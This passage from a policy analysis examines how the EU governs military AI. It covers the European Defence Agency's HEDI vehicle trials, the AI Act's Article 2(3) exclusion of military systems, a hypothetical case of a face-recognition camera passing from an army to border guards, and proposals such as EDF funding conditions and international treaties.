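The agency tests actual machines through HEDI. Its first field trial, in Italy in summer 2025, tested unmanned vehicles that carry supplies. Over five weeks, six companies ran 18 air and ground systems through 333 missions, at a total cost of €1.2 million, according to the agency's *Autonomous Systems for Cross-Domain Logistics* (2025). That is about as much as one of the smaller AGILE grants. The trial had three phases of increasing difficulty. The testing framework progressed from single vehicles to groups and then to air and ground vehicles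 together, and the simulated conditions progressed from natural obstacles to active interference.

The agency concluded that the vehicles had shown "robust safety" and were ready to become military equipment. Its briefing gives the number of missions but not how many succeeded or how often a person had to step in, so outsiders cannot judge how autonomous the vehicles were. More usefully, the agency found that national requirements for test areas differ so much that they slow trials, and it wants common minimum rules and quicker access. It is also preparing a Rapid Adoption Blueprint, a set of good practices for moving a new technology from trial to use.

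The next trials followed up on part of this. According to Defence Online's *Portugal to host OPEX* (2026), the agency chose the Santa Margarida training area in Portugal for October 2026, and the site was becoming a regulatory sandbox, where developers can try new technology under controlled conditions. The Brussels Times reported in *Switzerland steps into EU defence trials with focus on unmanned systems* that another trial was due in November at a Swiss army site in the Jura. On 13 November the agency announced that it was testing drones in Switzerland to support troops in urban combat.

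Ukraine took part in the Italian trial, and the agency is also working on BraveTech EU, an initiative that connects European and Ukrainian defence innovators. In European Defence Matters, Kallas writes that HEDI will use lessons from Ukraine's battlefield to move promising ideas from experiment to purchase. Of the agency's work, this comes closest to what Kubilius wants, but the agency differs in inviting soldiers and ministry experts to the trial, in the hope that those who have seen a machine work will later order it.

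### A larger agency

The European Defence Agency (2026) announced that defence ministers agreed in May 2026 to strengthen the agency in three steps. They endorsed the first, which focuses on innovation, experiments and purchasing. The other two are due in 2027 and 2028. HEDI is to become a full innovation centre, and a new procurement centre will let the agency run several joint purchases at once. Gessant reported that the agency had 235 staff in December 2025 and that Denk expected 50 more by the end of 2026.

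The procurement centre will handle only services and off-the-shelf equipment, which is an important limit for AI. A ready-made service that analyses satellite images would qualify, but a system that engineers must first adapt to each army's sensors probably would not.

None of the eight areas for joint work that ministers endorsed on 17 November is an AI project by name. The most important one for AI may be a secure, federated cloud for defence, which Denk counts among the "strategic enablers" of European defence, Nordic Defence Sector reported. Armed forces need somewhere to store sensitive data and run large models, and most could not build that alone at a reasonable price. Unmanned ground vehicles, also on the list, are likely to use AI too.

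The agency's own budget will not pay for such projects. At €78 million for 2027, it is less than half a per cent of the €17 billion that member states spent on defence research and development in 2025. In 2025 the agency ran 87 projects that groups of states paid for separately. They were worth €558 million in total, according to the European Defence Agency (2026), though that sum probably covers several years.

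### Can guidance work if nobody has to follow it?

The white paper binds neither ministries nor companies, so a supplier in a hurry can skip the risk assessment, and an equally rushed ministry can let it. Industry's large share of the authorship makes this worse, since faster approval of updates would benefit the companies that sell them. But the group also asks for evaluations that favour no product and for trained experts to oversee ethical requirements throughout development, both of which would disadvantage a company with a weak system. Engineers from Thales or Airbus also know where such systems fail, and few ministries could have written the technical chapters without them.

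Defenders of the voluntary approach reply that states adopt only what they have helped to shape. Military aviation gives this argument some support. The agency developed a guidebook of airworthiness criteria, and the working group's annex uses it to describe Europe's rules for certifying military aircraft. National authorities apply such criteria and can refuse a certificate. It is less clear who would do this for a planning tool or a ground robot.

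The ministries' approval of the white paper in December 2024 is weak evidence that they will use it, because the guidance isn't binding. A tender that required bidders to assess AI risks before the critical design review, or to prove some of the 45 properties, would be much stronger evidence. Ministries don't have to report whether they follow the guidance, and they often keep military specifications secret, so a ministry could adopt the whole process or abandon it without the public finding out.

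## Should the AI Act cover military AI?

Unlike the EDA's white paper, which defence ministries can ignore, the AI Act is binding on companies that sell AI to civilian customers in the EU. The Act bans a few uses of AI. For other risky uses, it requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses the system, to check that it meets rules on matters such as risk management, data and cybersecurity. Article 2(3) excludes military AI from the Act. Civil-society groups have objected to this exclusion since the law was a draft, though their objections concern surveillance at least as much as weapons.

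### What the exclusion covers

*Article 2 Scope* currently exempts AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" they serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes. This test applies when a company first sells a system and whenever anyone puts it into service or uses it.

The word "exclusively" keeps dual-use products inside the Act. A company that markets one system to both soldiers and police officers must make it comply. *Recital 24*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out this rule. But the Act doesn't apply to the soldiers' own use of the system, or to an army's use of a civilian product for defence, whether or not the army modifies it.

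The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so a private contractor that flies surveillance drones for a defence ministry gets the same exemption as the ministry. In its guidelines of February 2025, reproduced by the law firm Sidley as *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the European Commission stressed that the exemption depends on a system's purposes and uses. An army is therefore not exempt just for being an army, and it would struggle to claim a military purpose if it used AI to sort applicants for civilian office jobs. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

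A less noticed sentence extends the exclusion to systems that are not sold in the EU, if their output is used there only for defence. For example, it would cover a system that an American company runs on servers in Virginia to analyse satellite images for the Dutch army.

Military systems lose the exemption when someone uses them for another purpose, even temporarily. Recital 24 mentions civilian, humanitarian, law enforcement and public security purposes. Whoever uses a system this way must ensure that it complies with the Act and, according to the Commission's guidelines, must verify this beforehand.

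### How the wording arose

The Commission's original proposal exempted only AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The Slovenian presidency of the Council then added an exemption for national security, according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a position paper by the civil-society legal organisation ECNL. Parliament, Council and Commission settled the final wording in the last stage of their negotiations. In *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, a report for the European land forces' organisation Finabel, Torregrosa Basco (2026) writes that some governments raised last-minute objections because they feared the existing text would make European companies less competitive. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) notes that the law ended up close to the Council's position.

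The phrase about the type of entity predates the AI Act. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about communications data, that the national security exception covers only purely governmental activity. Governments responded in 2021 by trying to add an exception for both public and private actors to a planned privacy law, according to Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024). That law stalled, and nearly the same words went into the AI Act.

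Parliament had been more interested in weapons. In September 2018 it called for international negotiations on a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and in a January 2021 resolution it again insisted on human control over them. Such resolutions put political pressure on governments but have no legal force.

Lingevicius finds that EU strategy documents describe military AI in three ways: as a transformation for which Europe must build up its own capabilities, as an arms race that makes Europe less secure, and as automation that could escape human control. He calls the result an "in-between position", in which the EU moves between being a military power, a market power and a power that exports its values. He argues that this ambiguity lets the EU present itself as it prefers, and the AI Act's exclusion of military AI fits that account well.

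### One camera, three customers

Suppose a company makes a camera system that compares faces in live video with a watch list. It sells the system only to an army, which installs it at the gates of its barracks. The AI Act's military exclusion applies, so the company needs no conformity assessment under the Act. The army's contract and national military rules determine what the cameras must be able to do.

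If the company also offers the system to a police force, it has to make the system comply with the Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that biometrics and law enforcement are both on the Act's list of high-risk areas. The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for a specific victim or preventing a specific terrorist attack. The army can still use its own cameras without meeting the Act's conditions. The company could avoid some of the work by making two versions, which Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers of such products to do.

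In the third and most awkward case, the army, still the company's only customer, lends its cameras to the border guards for a summer. If the guards use them to look for smugglers, the Act applies to the system, and the guards must make sure it complies before they switch it on. To do that, they need to know how the company trained it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, clarified what a product's original provider must give anyone who turns it into a high-risk system: technical documentation, a list of known flaws and access for testing. But a provider avoids this duty if it clearly specifies that customers are not to make such a change, and a defence company can easily put that in the manual. It is also doubtful whether the duty binds a company whose original sale fell outside the Act. The guards could then have a legal obligation they cannot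 meet, and their safe course would be to return the cameras.

The government could instead declare that the guards are protecting national security, for example against saboteurs sent by a hostile state. The EU's own border agency, Frontex, could not borrow the cameras on that basis, because the Commission considers the activities of EU security agencies to be covered by the Act.

### Models supplied to armed forces

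The military exclusion in Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems", while the exclusions later in the same article for scientific research and for development before a product reaches the market mention "AI systems or AI models". The natural reading is that the military exclusion does not cover models.

The difference between a model and a system matters because the Act has separate duties for companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. A model is the trained core of a product, and a system is what people use. For example, the European Commission explains in its guidance on AI agents that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it usually has an interface.

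A company that sells a language model to both banks and an army keeps its duties under the AI Act as a model provider. If a contractor builds a mission-planning tool on that model for the army alone, the tool is an AI system, so the military exclusion covers it. It is less clear how the Act treats a model made to order for one army. On a literal reading, the company that sells it has the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A government could argue that Article 2(3) also protects national security competences in general terms, and that nobody placed the model on the market in the ordinary sense. An army that trains a model for its own use is less likely to have these duties, because they begin when a model is placed on the market.

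### The case for leaving armies out

Defenders of the exclusion first point to the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security each state's own responsibility. They also argue that the Act is the wrong kind of law for weapons. It mostly regulates products according to whether their risks to health, safety and fundamental rights are acceptable, and that test makes little sense for a missile's targeting software, which exists to help kill people.

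International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, suits military AI better than the AI Act does. It requires armed forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, states must also examine whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* argues that rules on lethal autonomous weapons belong at the international level, since a regional law would bind only one side in most of the wars Europe fears.

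Secrecy and speed are also reasons not to apply the Act to military AI. The Act requires providers of many high-risk systems to register them in a database and document how they work. Such documentation for a military sensor would show an enemy how to fool it. The EDA's working group has no method yet for approving an overnight update to a fighter's AI, and a civilian-style assessment would delay approval further.

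Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that military AI does have some governance, because procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory" for defence systems. He has a point, since armies don't pay suppliers whose systems fail acceptance tests. But outsiders can rarely check what those standards require of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence partly because many of the rules are unpublished, so their absence from the public record "cannot be distinguished from non-existence". Exemptions similar to the AI Act's recur across the jurisdictions in that study. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in the text reproduced by Springlex (2024), also exempts products developed or modified exclusively for defence.

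### The case for rules inside military use

Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi objects mainly to the timing. If regulators see a military system only when it reaches the civilian market, they can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data or what they assumed during development. For example, if the company trained the borrowed cameras on faces filmed at wartime checkpoints, an inspector who received only the finished product might never find out.

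Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX says military developers may train AI on classified material, on data about people who never consented, or on a sample skewed by the operation that produced it. He also doubts that one check would be enough, because military systems keep changing.

Ajanovic wants prohibitions, safeguards and oversight to apply to military and national security uses of AI. He thinks such systems are designed from the start to treat people as potential threats, and that they keep this design when police adopt them. His position goes further than calling for better checks when military systems move into civilian use, because it would require armies to accept limits on what they build for themselves.

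In 2022, ECNL asked for less and did not try to bring combat under the Act. Its paper, endorsed by EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and other groups, complained that the EU treaties do not define "military purposes". It gave the example of soldiers on a peacekeeping mission who use face and emotion recognition on the local population, which raises the questions of whether that is a military purpose and whether the answer would change if civilian staff on the same mission used the same equipment. ECNL also warned that governments could revive banned surveillance tools by invoking national security, and wanted them to show that any such exemption was strictly necessary and proportionate.

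ECNL's replacement text would have exempted only "operations having military or defence implications" under the EU's common foreign and security policy. Read literally, that covers EU missions but not a national army defending its own territory, so it would have conflicted with the treaty. The paper's criticism is stronger than its proposed wording. Defenders of the Act's military exemption have the stronger argument on weapons, because a conformity assessment is a poor way to judge an attack. But a camera that recognises faces raises much the same questions at a barracks gate as at a railway station, and they give no reason why nobody outside the ministry should examine it.

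### Is a military label enough?

When an AI system is sold, whether the Act covers it depends largely on how the provider describes it. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider puts in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation, as the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) show. A company that describes its product as purely military doesn't have to prove this to a civilian regulator before selling it. If someone then uses the product for policing and a regulator learns of it, the description no longer exempts it from the Act.

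EU courts have been strict about such exceptions. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court held that a state cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by taking a measure for national security. It defined national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. Later judgments, cited in the Commission's guidelines, exclude road safety and the organisation of the courts from that definition. A state that relies on Article 346 of the TFEU, the treaty's exception for essential security interests, must also show that the exception is necessary, as the Council of the EU acknowledges in the preamble to a firearms regulation.

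Vogiatzoglou argues from this case law that the AI Act's exclusion is too wide, because it covers private companies and the Court's reading of the treaties overrides ordinary legislation. The argument is plausible but untested. The earlier cases mostly concerned governments that wanted to escape rules already in force, whereas here Parliament and the Council decided how far the law should reach. The judges would also find it hard to interpret the exclusion as limited to government activity, because its text expressly rejects that limit, so they would have to strike part of it down.

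A government would probably win a dispute over whether the AI Act's exclusion covers a combat drone. It would have a weaker case if a private contractor ran a domestic surveillance system in the name of national security. Even if the exclusion applied, the contractor would still have to follow EU data protection rules where the system used personal data collected by private companies or the police. Until someone brings a case, the Commission and national authorities apply the exclusion, and Vogiatzoglou expects practice to differ between countries.

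### Does military AI reach the police?

Ajanovic describes a "continuous demand" for adapting military and security technology to other fields, and says authorities routinely use terrorist-detection tools against street activists. ECNL gives the example of Pegasus, Israeli spyware that was nominally for national security but allegedly was also used for law enforcement and led to human rights violations.

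These cases are serious but provide weak evidence about military AI in particular. Pegasus is a hacking tool. Slijper points to facial recognition companies such as Clearview AI, which reportedly works closely with the US immigration agency ICE, and Corsight, whose software an Israeli military intelligence unit has used. These examples show that military and civilian authorities use the same kind of technology, but not that an army's system later went to the police. Much of the technology may move in the other direction. Useful AI typically starts with commercial suppliers and then enters military systems, according to research that Vogiatzoglou cites.

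European companies do both civilian and military work. Indra promotes its IndraMind platform for defence operations and for modernising civilian infrastructure. HENSOLDT makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft, but told Besliu that neither the computers nor the sensors had gone into civilian use. The EU also wants more exchange between the two fields. In a text on opening EU programmes to defence, the European Parliament (2025) welcomes "mutually beneficial spill-over effects" between them.

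None of this shows how often police forces end up with systems developed for armies, or whether anyone then carries out the required checks. A register of such transfers would help, and governments could keep one without revealing how the systems work. Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will develop products for national security alone, since a product that complies with the Act can be sold to more customers. That view was reasonable in 2024, but a purely military product looks more profitable now that defence budgets are growing so fast.

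### After the EDF grant ends

The EDF's rule on autonomous weapons applies when the Commission decides what to fund. A consortium could build a prototype in which a person approves every strike, and a ministry could later buy a version without that step. The EU wouldn't own the product, and the AI Act wouldn't cover it. Besliu reports that no single EU institution has the authority to track EDF-funded AI after a project ends, or to check whether it complies with humanitarian law. She contrasts this with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversees systems from development to deployment.

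The Commission describes the EDF as only a research and development instrument, which in effect leaves oversight to the member states. Gambula considers this unavoidable because the treaties rule out American-style central oversight, and he is probably right about the law. The arrangement is still politically uncomfortable, because EU taxpayers fund the first version of a weapon but have no common body that can tell them what became of it. National authorities may well be checking these systems carefully, but nobody else can know unless they publish something about it.

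Deleting the military exclusion would still leave much of what the European Defence Fund pays for outside the AI Act. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

### The 2026 amendments and the officials

Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 but left the military exclusion in Article 2(3) unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July. It replaced two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one. Besides moving deadlines, it added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which take effect in December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

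The new deadlines affect military systems that are transferred to civilian use. The high-risk duties for areas such as policing and border control now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to the law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). Until then, the border guards in the example would have to comply with the Act's bans but would not need a conformity assessment.

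Kubilius's reported remarks on Anthropic and Palantir concern suppliers and include no view on the Act's exclusion of military AI. The Commission's clearest statement on the exclusion is in its guidelines, which explain it without questioning it. The EDA's white paper suggests that armed forces could borrow useful ideas from the Act's high-risk requirements.

### Other ways to set limits

A separate EU law on military AI is the most ambitious alternative. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) considers lawmakers unlikely to add military AI to the Act, but proposes a European agreement modelled on the Act's risk levels. Torregrosa Basco goes further, proposing a law that covers a system's whole life and possibly bans lethal autonomous weapons. She concedes that this would probably require a treaty change, and also suggests a narrower law on research, development and entry to the market, where the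 EU already has powers. The narrower law is legally more promising, since the AI Act itself rests mainly on the EU's powers over the internal market. But the Council, which wanted the wider exclusion, would have to agree.

The EU can attach conditions to its funding without new powers. Torregrosa Basco proposes such conditions for AI that could cause great harm, and the EDF already has one on autonomous weapons. To address Ajanovic's complaint about timing, the EU could also require funded companies to record the origin of their training data during the project and keep the records in case the product later moves to civilian use. The obvious time to add this requirement is the next EU budget, which starts in 2028. It would not bind ministries that pay for their own AI.

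Common purchasing standards would apply to those ministries if they chose to join. Gambula points to EDSTAR, the EDA's reference system for defence standards, and to the commitments that states make under PESCO, the EU framework for joint defence projects. National authorities decide whether to adopt them. The EDA's joint purchases are a more practical starting point, because a requirement in a contract binds the supplier even when the standard it is based on is voluntary.

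An international treaty could bind Europe's potential adversaries too, if they joined. Torregrosa Basco suggests a new treaty or an additional protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. But by January 2026, when she wrote, governments had discussed autonomous weapons under that convention for more than a decade without reaching consensus. Some wanted a ban, while others preferred regulations or codes of conduct. Rules on autonomous weapons would also not cover face-recognising cameras. The Council of Europe's convention on AI could have covered them, but governments wrote a national security exception into that treaty too.
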